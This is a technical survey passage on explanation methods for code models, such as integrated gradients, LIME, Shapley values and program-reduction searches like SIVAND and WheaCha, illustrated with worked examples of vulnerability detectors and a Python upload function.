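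Transformers add a difficulty because attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues' proof does not cover such multiplications. When a network computes x₁ · x₂, the requirement to pass on all the relevance fixes the total for the two factors but not how to split it. One rule might give each factor half, while another might treat x₁ as a gate and give everything to x₂. Pintore and colleagues applied AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for transformers, to vulnerability detectors, along with attention weights and integrated gradients.

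### Deletion, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest deletion method removes one token and measures how far the output falls:

D_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

This takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the original code and one for each deletion. The same method also applies to models that generate code. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) studies models that turn a building regulation into a Python script. It deletes each word of the regulation in turn, apart from very common ones such as "the", and scores the word by how much the log probability of the script drops. A positive score means the word made the script more likely.

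LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many tokens at a time. It creates a large number of versions of the input, each with a random selection of tokens missing, and runs the model on all of them. A vector z of ones and zeros records which tokens each version keeps. LIME then fits a linear model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_n z_n

by minimising

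Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the model's output for that version. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. The coefficient φ_i is the score of token i, and the user can limit how many tokens get a score other than 0. Because the versions are random, a second run can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

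Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with no tokens and adding them back one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of token i is the average change in the output when token i arrives, over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of tokens that does not contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrive before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call their version SHAP. They prove that, among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores plus a starting value for the empty input add up to the output, missing features score 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that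 the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

The exact calculation is out of reach for most code. The upload function from the first section has 30 Python tokens, so it has 2³⁰ possible versions, or about a billion. Treating each of its six lines as a unit leaves only 64. For longer inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that a linear fit like LIME's recovers the Shapley values if the weights are

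π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of units kept and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The fit must also match the full and the empty input exactly. With six lines, a version that keeps only one line gets the same weight as a version that lacks only one, and six times the weight of a version with three lines. So Shapley values depend heavily on how the model responds to scraps of code, whereas LIME gives more weight to nearly complete programs.

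Some detectors take a graph of the program as input, with statements as nodes and data or control dependences as edges. GNNExplainer, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), scores the edges of such a graph by learning a mask. If A is the table of edges, X the features of the nodes and y the predicted label, the method looks for a table of numbers M that minimises

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties

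Here σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The penalties favour small masks with values near 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts M, and the edges with high values at the end form the explanation. The method can also learn a mask over the features of each node, but *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) omits this mask for program graphs because the individual numbers in a statement's embedding have no meaning. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the objective captures whether the chosen edges are sufficient for the prediction, so they may still be unnecessary. The method is also related to gradients. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, when a node's score is a sum of contributions from its neighbours, the best mask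 keeps exactly the edges for which gradient times input is positive.

### Two detectors with the same scores

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a C function calls `strcpy` and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the function has a fixed-size buffer and 0 otherwise. A crude detector labels the function vulnerable if either cue is present, computing min(1, x₁ + x₂). A more sensible detector requires both cues, computing x₁ · x₂. Both detectors output 1 for a function that contains both cues. The table gives each cue's score for that function, with 0 as the baseline.

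| Method | Either cue is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Both cues are needed: x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Single deletion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The crude detector is saturated, so its gradient is 0, and deleting one cue doesn't change its output because the other cue is still there. Shrikumar and colleagues use essentially this example to show that both gradients and deletion can miss important inputs. For the sensible detector, the gradient with respect to each cue is 1, and deleting either cue changes the output from 1 to 0.

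Integrated gradients average each cue's gradient along a path on which both cues rise together from 0 to 1. For the crude detector, the gradient is 1 until both cues reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. For the sensible detector, the gradient for one cue equals the value of the other, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5. Shapley values also give each cue 0.5 for both detectors, because they average over the orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue added raises the crude detector's output to 1, the second raises the sensible detector's output to 1, and each cue comes first in half the orders.

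Two detectors can therefore have the same heatmap, with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but react differently to an edit. If a programmer replaces `strcpy` with a copy that respects the buffer's size, the sensible detector stops warning but the crude one doesn't. Single deletion does separate these two detectors, but it can't distinguish the crude one from a detector that labels every function "vulnerable", because both get scores of 0 and 0.

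LIME's scores depend on how much more weight it gives to versions close to the original. If all four combinations of cues have equal weight, each cue scores 0.5 for both detectors. If the full function instead has a weight of 1, each version with one cue missing has 0.5, and the version with neither has 0.1, each cue scores 0.2 for the crude detector and 0.8 for the sensible one. Both weightings give valid scores, but a reader can't interpret the scores without knowing the weights.

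A better formula would not remove the problem as long as each token gets only one number. Ancona and colleagues considered the requirement that the scores for any group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and single deletion can meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word is such a model. On other models, the methods have different strengths. In tests on image and text classifiers, single deletion best identified the few most important features, but its scores matched the output changes less closely as the groups grew. Integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many features.

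Methods can also divide credit between two inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues object to a version of DeepLIFT that also credits only the smaller input, because it hides the relevance of the other. Crediting only x₁ fits the fact that a small change to x₂ has no effect, while splitting the credit fits the fact that removing x₂ takes the output to 0.

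### A baseline that is not a program

In image recognition, a black picture is a valid input that shows nothing, but code has no obvious equivalent. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, which they acknowledged don't correspond to any valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero is a natural limit as importance decreases. This argument concerns text models and may not hold for code tokens such as a bracket or `return`.

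Other baselines include the padding token, which fills short inputs to a fixed length, and the mask token, which hides a word that the model predicts during training. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists all three and notes that the choice affects the results. Pintore and colleagues give a sequence of padding tokens as an example baseline for code. A detector normally receives padding only after the end of a function, never as the whole input.

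*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a good case for the mask token in its own model, which learned to predict masked tokens at every position. But the paper notes that models that generate text from left to right have no trained equivalent. The case is also weaker for CodeBERT, whose training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so an input of only masks is unfamiliar to it.

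The points between the baseline and the program have the same problem. The vector halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and `strcpy` usually isn't the embedding of any token. Some variants of integrated gradients follow a bent path that stays closer to real embeddings, and Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends one of them for language models. But even if every point on the path matched a real token, the resulting sequence would rarely be a program.

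The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. Suppose a detector gives the upload function a 95% probability of being safe and gives the baseline, a sequence of padding tokens, 94%. The scores for "safe" then add up to 0.01, however much the detector relies on the check in line 3. The check may have a large positive score that is offset by a negative score for the call to `save`, or every token may have a score near 0.

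Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For code, a natural answer is another program, such as the same function with the flaw repaired. The scores would then divide the difference between the detector's outputs for the two versions among the tokens. But the two programs have to line up token by token, which is easy if a repair changes a number and hard if it inserts three lines.

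### Deletions that break or change the program

Deletion methods avoid blended embeddings, but they often produce text that isn't a valid program. The upload function has 30 Python tokens, and removing any one of 21 of them, such as a bracket or the `if`, causes a syntax error. Methods that delete many tokens at once are unlikely to do better. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) reports that a method that shortened programs without regard to syntax produced valid programs only about 10% of the time.

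A model will usually score the broken code anyway, because most code models, as Wang and colleagues note, do not require programs that compile. If the output falls after the removal of a bracket, the model may have relied on that bracket, or it may simply respond unpredictably to broken code. (Some tests of faithfulness retrain the model on altered inputs to separate these possibilities.)

The nine permitted deletions have a different problem, which is that a deletion can change what the program does. Removing `not` from line 3 makes the function reject `.png` files and save everything else. Removing `return` from line 4 leaves the string `"rejected"` on a line of its own, which is legal Python that does nothing, so the function saves every file. In both cases a good detector should change its answer, because the edit introduces a new flaw. The score correctly measures how the model responds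 to that edit, but "importance of the word `not`" describes it poorly.

Replacing a token instead of deleting it can keep the code natural. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) hides a token and has a language model fill the gap with a plausible replacement. The score then depends on the replacement, since replacing `strcpy` with a safer function tests something different from replacing it with another unsafe one. For a closing bracket, the only plausible replacement may be the same bracket, in which case the score will be 0 even if the model being explained relies heavily on that bracket.

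Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the presence or absence of parts of an input can't explain some behaviour. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where no single patch of the picture is responsible for the label. A code model that relied on the order of two statements would raise the same problem, because deleting either one doesn't test whether their order matters.

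### Repeated names and split names

Programs repeat identifiers far more than prose repeats content words. Suppose a detector answers "vulnerable" whenever a function contains the name `password`, and the name appears k ≥ 2 times. Deleting one occurrence leaves the others, so the output doesn't change and single deletion gives every occurrence a score of 0. Shapley values average the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could be added. Only the first `password` added changes the output, and each occurrence is first in 1/k of the orders, so each scores 1/k.

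Splitting credit among repeated occurrences of a name can reverse a ranking. For example, a detector might add 0.7 to its score if `password` appears in a function and 0.3 if the function contains a `goto`. If `password` occurs five times and `goto` once, the Shapley values are 0.14 for each `password` and 0.3 for the `goto`. A heatmap would shade the `goto` darkest, although `password` has more than twice as much influence overall.

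Summing the scores of all occurrences corrects the Shapley values but not the single-deletion scores, which still add up to zero. Another option is to remove all occurrences together. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as doing this for text represented as word counts, where switching off a word sets its count to 0. In code, removing every occurrence of a variable would break most statements that use it. Renaming the variable everywhere keeps the program valid and normally leaves its behaviour unchanged, but it tests only whether the model relies on the name. The model might ignore the name and still rely on where the variable's value goes.

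Tokenizers cause the opposite problem by splitting one name into several tokens. If a tokenizer splits `endswith` into `ends` and `with`, deleting `ends` leaves `with`, a Python keyword. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a tool that lets users group tokens into larger units and remove each unit as a whole. Grouping the pieces before removal is better than adding up their scores afterwards, because the sum can depend on how the tokenizer split the name.

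For example, suppose a model's output is 1 only if both `name` and `endswith` are present. As whole words, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If `endswith` is split into two tokens and the model needs both, each of the three tokens gets one third. Adding the two tokens together gives `endswith` two thirds and leaves `name` with one third, even though the model still needs both words. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same thirds if the model multiplies the three cues together.

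Adding scores also lets positive and negative ones cancel. If two tokens on a line score +0.4 and −0.4, the line's total is 0, the same as for a line the model ignores. Adding absolute values gives 0.8 but hides the direction. Pintore and colleagues added the token scores on each line and rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1, so readers can't tell from the rescaled scores which lines counted against the verdict.

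### What access each method needs

Lyu and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which need access to a model's internals, from black-box methods, which need only its inputs and outputs.

| Method | Access | Runs of the model for n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Parameters | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Parameters and a rule for each type of layer | 1, plus a backward pass |
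| Integrated gradients | Parameters | Usually 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |
| GNNExplainer | Parameters of a model that reads graphs | One per step of learning the mask, each with a backward pass |
| Single deletion | Outputs | n + 1 |
| LIME | Outputs | One per random version, often thousands |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ for exact values, fewer with sampling |

Companies offer many code models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Users of such models can't compute gradients, so of these methods they can use only single deletion, LIME and Shapley values. FeatureSHAP, the scoring method of Vitale and colleagues, is one of these gradient-free methods. Users can run a gradient method on a similar open model, but the scores explain that model rather than the closed one.

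Bau Lab's notes advise against LIME and Shapley values for transformers, on the grounds that both methods assume tokens make separate, additive contributions and that transformers cannot represent additive functions. That is a fair warning about how to read the scores, but a weak reason to prefer gradients. Shapley values exist for any function, and for the two detectors above, neither of which is additive, integrated gradients gave the same scores as Shapley values. The notes also call single deletion "ground truth", which is hard to accept when it gives both cues of the crude detector a score of 0.

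Even black-box methods work well only if the interface reports probabilities. If it returns only "vulnerable" or "safe", the user can't see that a deletion lowered the probability of "vulnerable" from 99% to 55%, because the answer stays the same. For generated code, the log-probability score requires an interface that reports how likely the model was to produce a given text. Without that, the user has to generate new code after each deletion and decide how to measure how much it differs from the original. Random variation between runs can then look like an effect of the deleted token.

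## Searching for the smallest code that decides a prediction

An attribution method scores every token, and the reader has to decide how high a score must be for a token to count as important. Some researchers avoid this cut-off by searching for a small piece of the program that is enough for the model to make the same prediction, or for a small edit that changes the prediction. Like single deletion, these searches need only the model's outputs.

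### Cutting code while the prediction holds

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) introduced SIVAND, which shortens a program for as long as a code model keeps giving the same prediction. Its search comes from delta debugging, which shrinks an input that crashes a program until only the part that triggers the crash remains. SIVAND splits the program in two and tests each half alone. If the model gives the same prediction for one half, the search continues with that half. If neither half works, SIVAND tries removing one piece at a time, then divides the program into smaller pieces and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction. A shorter result may still exist, because the search doesn't test every combination of tokens.

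Their first example is a Java method that sets up a screen in an Android app. The model code2vec correctly named it `onCreate`. When SIVAND removed single characters instead of tokens, the method shrank to this:

```
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The first `onCreate` is the method name the model has to predict from the body. The body now contains only a call to another method of the same name. The code for the Android screen is gone, and so is `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method extends an inherited one. The model still gave `onCreate` a probability of 79%.

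On average, SIVAND removed 61% to 62% of the tokens for two naming models. For two models that detect wrongly used variables, it had to keep the variables themselves but removed 89% to 94% of the other tokens. It removed about the same share whether the prediction was right or wrong, so a short remainder is not a sign of a mistake. The search is slow for naming models, taking one to two minutes per method. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) puts the time at hundreds of hours for 10,000 functions.

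Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used the same kind of search to audit vulnerability detectors. They shortened functions that a detector had correctly flagged, making only cuts that let the code still compile. They then used Infer, a conventional analysis tool, to check whether the shortest version still had the original flaw. If it did not, they counted the original detection as a miss. Counted this way, recall (the share of vulnerable functions that a detector catches) fell from above 90% to around 60%.

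This is good evidence that the detectors will flag code without the flaw, but weaker evidence about why they flagged the original functions. Either the flaw or some irrelevant cue might be enough for a detector to flag a function. The search could then cut the flaw and keep the cue, even though the detector would also have flagged the function without the cue.

### Code that is enough but not needed

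The result also depends on the unit of code the search removes. In another of Rabin and colleagues' examples, code2vec correctly predicted the name `main`. Removing nodes of the syntax tree left an empty method with one parameter, `String args`. Removing single characters shortened the parameter's name to `r` but kept a call to something named `Main`. Either remainder is enough for the prediction, and the search can't show which one the model relied on in the full program, if it relied on either.

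Wang and colleagues make this the starting point for WheaCha. Their main example is the method from the first section that adds an item to a list, which the model seq-GNN named `addItem` with 74% probability. The method ends by logging a message with `log("Add item;");`. Given only that statement, the model still predicted `addItem`, so SIVAND could have returned the statement as the explanation. But when Wang and colleagues removed it from the full method, the probabilities of the model's top five names hardly changed. They report that removing the code SIVAND found almost never changed a prediction.

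The unchanged probabilities are stronger evidence that the model ignored the log message than the unchanged prediction alone, since another cue could have taken the message's place and kept the prediction the same. At 74%, the probability still had room to move, so losing a cue the model relied on should have visibly changed it.

WheaCha therefore sets four conditions. Let P be the program, F a fragment of P, and M(P) the label the model predicts for P.

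1. F is part of the program: its tokens occur in P in the same order.
2. F is sufficient: M(F) = M(P).
3. F is necessary: M(P without F) ≠ M(P).
4. F is minimum: no shorter fragment meets the other three conditions.

Wang and colleagues call such a fragment the wheat and the rest of the program the chaff. Their proof that every prediction has wheat assumes that removing the whole function body changes the prediction. That assumption is reasonable for most predicted method names. But a vulnerability detector would presumably label an empty function safe, so a function it labels safe may have no wheat.

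### Reduce and Mutate

Checking every fragment of a program with n tokens would take up to 2ⁿ tests. Wang and colleagues instead search in two steps, which they call Reduce and Mutate. Reduce tests each statement alone, then pairs of statements, then larger groups, and stops at the smallest size that gives a sufficient and necessary group. On the `addItem` method, single statements gave these results:

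| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| `List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();` | Not sufficient |
| `if (position > mItems.size())` | Not sufficient |
| `return;` | Not sufficient |
| `mItems.add(position, genItem());` | Sufficient and necessary |
| `notifyItemInserted(position);` | Fails at least one condition |
| `log("Add item;");` | Sufficient but not necessary |

Only the call to `add` passes, so Mutate continues with that statement. It tries to delete each part in turn and keeps a deletion if the fragment is still sufficient and necessary. If a deletion fails, Mutate replaces the part with a word that was not in the model's training data, to test whether the model depends on that particular name or only on having some name in that position. Mutate could delete `position` and `genItem()` but could neither delete nor replace `mItems` or `add`, so the search ends with `mItems.add();`.

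Removing this fragment from the full method leaves the arguments `position` and `genItem()` without the call they belonged to, so WheaCha keeps them in the method as separate statements. For this altered method, seq-GNN predicted `retQueue`.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on four models: code2vec, seq-GNN, CodeBERT and GGNN, a graph network that detects wrongly used variables. In more than a million programs, Reduce never needed more than three statements. The final fragments averaged 6 to 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 when delta debugging searched for code that was both sufficient and necessary. To check for even shorter fragments, Wang and colleagues tested all shorter candidates for 79,208 programs, which took almost three months. They found none, but they tested only programs with few tokens or small fragments.

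Between 49% and 78% of the fragments, depending on the model and dataset, consisted only of single identifiers. For one sorting method, the variable name `swapped` was enough to decide the prediction. Nearly all the rest were simple expressions, such as a loop that runs while `done` is false. Two of the models also receive information about how values move between variables, but fewer than 3% of their fragments depended on it.

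### Comparison with attribution scores

Integrated gradients' top five tokens for the `addItem` method were all outside `mItems.add();`, but they included the name `mItems` from elsewhere in the method. Wang and colleagues count this as a miss, though a reader who cares about names would count it as a partial success.

They then checked whether the highest-scoring tokens in each of the 79,208 programs included the whole fragment. The table shows the share of programs in which they did, as a range across the four models.

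| Method | Top 10% of tokens | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38–53% | 51–63% | 60–69% |
| Integrated gradients | 2–8% | 9–14% | 23–30% |
| SHAP | 4–6% | 6–16% | 55–74% |

Program size partly explains the figures in the first column. A fragment of eight tokens can't fit into the top 10% unless the program has at least about 80 tokens, and half the programs tested with code2vec had five statements or fewer. Low figures are therefore unsurprising, but attention's figures are remarkably high. For code2vec, this may be partly because the model gives attention to paths through the syntax tree, and the top 10% of paths may touch far more than 10% of the tokens.

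Wang and colleagues don't compare the last column with chance, so the rough estimate here is not theirs. A random 90% of a program's tokens includes all k tokens of a fragment with a probability of about 0.9ᵏ. The fragments averaged 9.4 tokens for code2vec and 8.2 for seq-GNN, which puts chance at around 40%. Attention scored 69% and 60% for these two models, and SHAP scored 55% and 61%. Integrated gradients scored only 28% and 26%, which is below chance. In about three quarters of the programs, they ranked at least one token of the fragment in the bottom tenth. Tokens with negative scores might explain this if the ranking put them last.

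Rabin and colleagues had also found that attention overlaps with the code that survives reduction. For code2vec, 64% of the surviving tokens were among an equally large set of high-attention tokens. SIVAND kept about 38% of the tokens, so a random set of the same size would have included about 38% of the surviving ones. Attention does better than chance in both comparisons, but each measures only its agreement with another explanation method.

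### Retraining and user studies

Nearly all the programs that WheaCha tests are unlike those the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues addressed this with a retraining check based on ROAR, a general test of attribution methods. They generated fragments from the training programs and asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether each fragment fit its original label. Fragments that passed kept their label, and a sample of the rejected ones received new labels. The researchers added both groups to the training data, retrained the models and searched for the fragments again. WheaCha found the same fragment as before in 92% to 97% of programs, compared with 38% to 46% for SIVAND.

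These results support WheaCha, but less strongly than Wang and colleagues suggest. The additional training data taught the models to predict `addItem` from code like `mItems.add();`, so it is not surprising that such fragments remained sufficient. SIVAND's explanations are unstable, but its low figure doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs are the cause. SIVAND stops at the first result that it cannot shorten by one token, and a slight change in the model can lead it to a different result, which could also explain the low figure.

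Wang and colleagues released the preprint in February 2021 and revised it until July 2022. In one study it includes, 32 data scientists rated explanations made from the fragments. For a given method, the system showed training programs with similar fragments, and participants rated the accuracy of these explanations 4.5 out of 5. A simpler system that compared whole methods scored 1.8. But the researchers had told participants beforehand that their technique finds the programs the model learned from, a claim the study should have tested. Some participants also pointed out that an accurate explanation helps little when the model relies on almost random bits of text.

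The 2023 journal version has a better test. The researchers gave users models with known defects, caused by mislabelled training data or misleading patterns in it, and asked them to identify the faulty ones. Users were far more accurate with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP. Because the researchers knew which models were faulty, they could measure whether users' answers were correct, which ratings can't do. The results show that the fragments help people spot these kinds of defect, but not that each fragment is faithful.

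### Is the fragment what the model used?

The comparison with attribution scores assumes that WheaCha's definition is right, because Wang and colleagues use their fragments as the correct answers. They also say that the other methods' poor results were to be expected, because those methods define importance differently. A low figure in the table therefore shows that two definitions disagree, but it doesn't establish that integrated gradients are wrong about the model.

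WheaCha's definition also misses some differences in reliance. It returns the same two cues, `strcpy` and the fixed-size buffer, for both detectors from the previous section, although either cue is enough for the crude detector and the sensible one needs both. WheaCha includes both cues for the crude detector because removing just one doesn't change the verdict. SIVAND would return one cue for the crude detector and two for the sensible one, so it distinguishes them here despite being the simpler method.

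Several equally short fragments may also decide the same prediction. Suppose a detector warns when it finds at least two of three cues, and a program contains all three. Any two cues are enough for a warning, and removing any two prevents it. All three pairs meet WheaCha's conditions, but a user who sees only one pair would wrongly conclude that the third cue doesn't matter. Shapley values would give each cue a third of the credit.

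Predictions are also not monotone, meaning that adding code to a sufficient fragment can make it insufficient. When Wang and colleagues applied delta debugging to the `addItem` method, it stopped at a fragment containing `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`. Removing any one of these made the fragment insufficient, even though `mItems` and `add` were sufficient without the other three. In Rabin and colleagues' `onCreate` example, the probability of the correct name fell to 46% during the search, then rose to 86% after further cuts.

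Vulnerability detectors behave the same way. Suneja and colleagues give the example of a C function that writes outside an array. A detector with an F1 score of 99% flagged the function, but no longer flagged it when the condition `b < a` became `b`, although the flaw was still there.

The log message shows why this matters for WheaCha. After `mItems.add();` was removed, the method still contained `log("Add item;");`, which is sufficient for `addItem` on its own, yet the model predicted `retQueue`. So a fragment, including `mItems.add();`, may have a different effect in isolation than in the full program. The necessity condition helps because it tests what happens when the fragment is removed from the full method. But together the two tests show only how the model responds to two edits, one of which removes nearly the whole method.

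### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the program that changes the model's output, such as replacing one name with another. Unlike a fragment, it shows what would have made the model answer differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* applied the idea to three models that made predictions about proposed code changes at Facebook. One predicted whether a change would slow a program down, another whether the change's author should include a screenshot with the test instructions, and the third whether the change might let untrusted data spread.

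In one example, a programmer replaced a fast operation, `genStoreHandle`, with a general one, `genHandle`, and made other changes nearby. The first model predicted a slowdown. According to the explanation, the model would not have predicted one if the programmer had used `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. This directs the programmer to the replaced operation rather than the other changes.

The system looks for such edits with the hide-and-replace method from the previous section, starting with single tokens. It records the replacements that change the prediction and, if there are none, hides more tokens at once. It replaces every occurrence of an identifier together, because engineers at Facebook found edits to single occurrences implausible and unhelpful. Explanations that combined edits from distant parts of the code also confused them, so the system prioritizes edits that are close together.

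The formal definition requires that the edit change the model's prediction, that it change the correct answer, and that the new code look like code the model was trained on. The second condition is meant to exclude adversarial examples, which are edits that cause a model to make a mistake without changing the correct answer. But it would also exclude some faithful explanations. The imaginary detector from the first section labels a function "vulnerable" whenever a buffer has size 64. Changing 64 to 65 reveals what the detector relies on, but the function is still vulnerable, so the edit fails the second condition.

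In practice, the system cannot check the correct answer and would report the edit anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* suggests treating a senseless explanation as a strong hint that the prediction is wrong. That advice would fail here because the detector classifies the function correctly but for a bad reason.

Three users at Facebook examined 30 predictions with their explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped them judge the predictions.

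The researchers also compared the edits with the reasons experts had given for their own judgments. They started with 30 code changes and kept the 11 for which the system found an edit of at most five tokens. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five edits matched the experts' reasons. A method that deletes tokens instead of replacing them won or tied in only two cases. The comparison measures plausibility, because the experts explained what matters in the code, not what the model used. The system found up to 124 explanations for a single change, so the order it shows them in can affect what a user concludes about the model.

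Researchers have since also used counterfactual code for training. *VISION* (2025) adds edited functions to a vulnerability detector's training data and shows heatmaps of a harmless function and its vulnerable counterpart together. More recently, researchers have had a language model write the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this on ordinary text and measures how much of the original each edit preserves, but doesn't claim that the edits are the smallest possible. One of its measures gives higher scores to edits that change words people had marked as evidence, so that measure also favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

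### Evidence from newer models

The four models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2018 to 2020, and a model from 2026 may behave differently. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) still cites WheaCha as evidence that code models often rely on shallow cues. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) looks for small sets of tokens behind each piece of generated code, but its example of a model that favours shallow cues, codeparrot-small, is small by current standards.

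The closest repetition on larger models shortens prompts instead of programs. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied delta debugging to a worked example that shows a language model how to turn descriptions of Python functions into logical formulas. They used six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The search kept a deletion only if the model's formulas for two test inputs stayed the same, and it repeated each successful test to guard against random variation.

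The search removed an average of 65% of the example's 1,749 characters, ranging from 38% for a Mistral model to 87% for the larger of two Llama models. It kept identifiers and logical expressions more often than notes on how the prompts were related. Large models can therefore also give the same answer after most of their input is removed, at least on this one task.

What remained depended on the model and its settings. At temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, Qwen-2.5-32b needed only 30% of the characters, but no other model produced usable output from that shortened prompt. At temperature 0.5, Qwen needed 44%, and the resulting prompt worked with all five other models.

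Alfageeh and colleagues call the surviving text causally necessary, but their search shows only that the text is sufficient and that they can't cut it further once the rest is gone. They did not test whether removing it from the full prompt changes the answer, so Wang and colleagues' objection to SIVAND applies here too.

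## Why highlighting an if statement does not show how the model uses it

Xu and colleagues, who supplied the `.png` rule behind the upload function, also describe a program that breaks it. The program checks whether an uploaded file's name ends in `.png`, but saves the file even if it doesn't. They suppose that a model labels this program safe and that a post-hoc explanation shows the model focusing on the presence of the `if` statement. The example is hypothetical, and they don't report testing a model on this program.

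A high attribution score on an `if` statement does not show how the model uses it. A model that understood the check perfectly would give the `if` a high score, but so could a model that did not understand it.

### Five versions of the upload function

Version A is the function from the first section, with a correct check.

```
1  def upload(name, data):
2      allowed = name.endswith(".png")
3      if not allowed:
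4          return "rejected"
5      save(name, data)
6      return "saved"
```

Version B replaces line 4 with `log("not a .png file")`. Version C lacks lines 3 and 4, so nothing uses the result of line 2. Version E lacks only the word `not`, so it rejects `.png` files and saves everything else. Version D behaves exactly like A but moves the check into a helper function and contains no `if`:

```
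def store(name, data):
    save(name, data)
    return "saved"

def store_png(name, data):
    return name.endswith(".png") and store(name, data)

def upload(name, data):
    return store_png(name, data) or "rejected"
```

Python evaluates what follows `and` only when what precedes it is true, so a file with the wrong ending never reaches `save`.

A keyword detector would label a program "unsafe" if the program calls `save` with no `if` above the call, and "safe" otherwise. A behaviour detector would label it "unsafe" if a file with the wrong ending can reach `save`, and "safe" otherwise.

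| Version | What happens to `virus.exe` | Keyword detector | Behaviour detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct check | Rejected | Safe | Safe |
| B: check only logs a warning | Saved | Safe | Unsafe |
| C: no check | Saved | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| D: correct check in a helper, no `if` | Rejected | Unsafe | Safe |
| E: inverted condition | Saved | Safe | Unsafe |

Deleting the whole `if` statement from A produces C, and both detectors switch from "safe" to "unsafe". Single deletion therefore gives the statement a score of 1 for both. Deleting any other statement changes neither verdict. (Without line 2, the function stops with an error at line 3, before it saves anything.) The two heatmaps are identical, even though one detector would classify a server that accepts every file as "safe".

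Removing several statements at once doesn't distinguish the detectors either. A has four top-level statements: the assignment, the `if` with its body, the call to `save` and the final `return`. There are 16 ways to keep or remove them, and both detectors output "unsafe" exactly when the `save` is kept and the `if` is removed. LIME and Shapley values use only the outputs on these programs, so they can't distinguish the detectors. For both detectors, the Shapley values for "safe" are 0.5 for the `if`, −0.5 for the `save` and 0 for the other two statements.

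The detectors disagree only on B, D and E. B and E change something inside the `if` statement, while D changes the program's form but not its meaning. Deleting tokens one at a time would include E, and `not` would score 0 for the keyword detector and 1 for the behaviour detector. But if a tool sums token scores by line, this difference may disappear again, because the keyword detector's score for `if` is added to the same line.

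One well-chosen edit is rarely enough to show how a detector uses an if statement. A third detector might output "safe" whenever the text contains the word "rejected". Its output would match the behaviour detector's on A, B, C and D, and differ only on E.

### One place, many properties

An explanation scores a place in the program, but the model relies on properties of the code, and one place can have many properties. Lines 3 and 4 of version A add an `if`, a negation, a `return`, the word "rejected", six tokens of length, and a check that stops files with the wrong ending. Deleting the statement removes all of these together, so any of them could explain the change in the output. Gradient methods don't delete code, but a large gradient at `if` still doesn't show what the model uses that token for.

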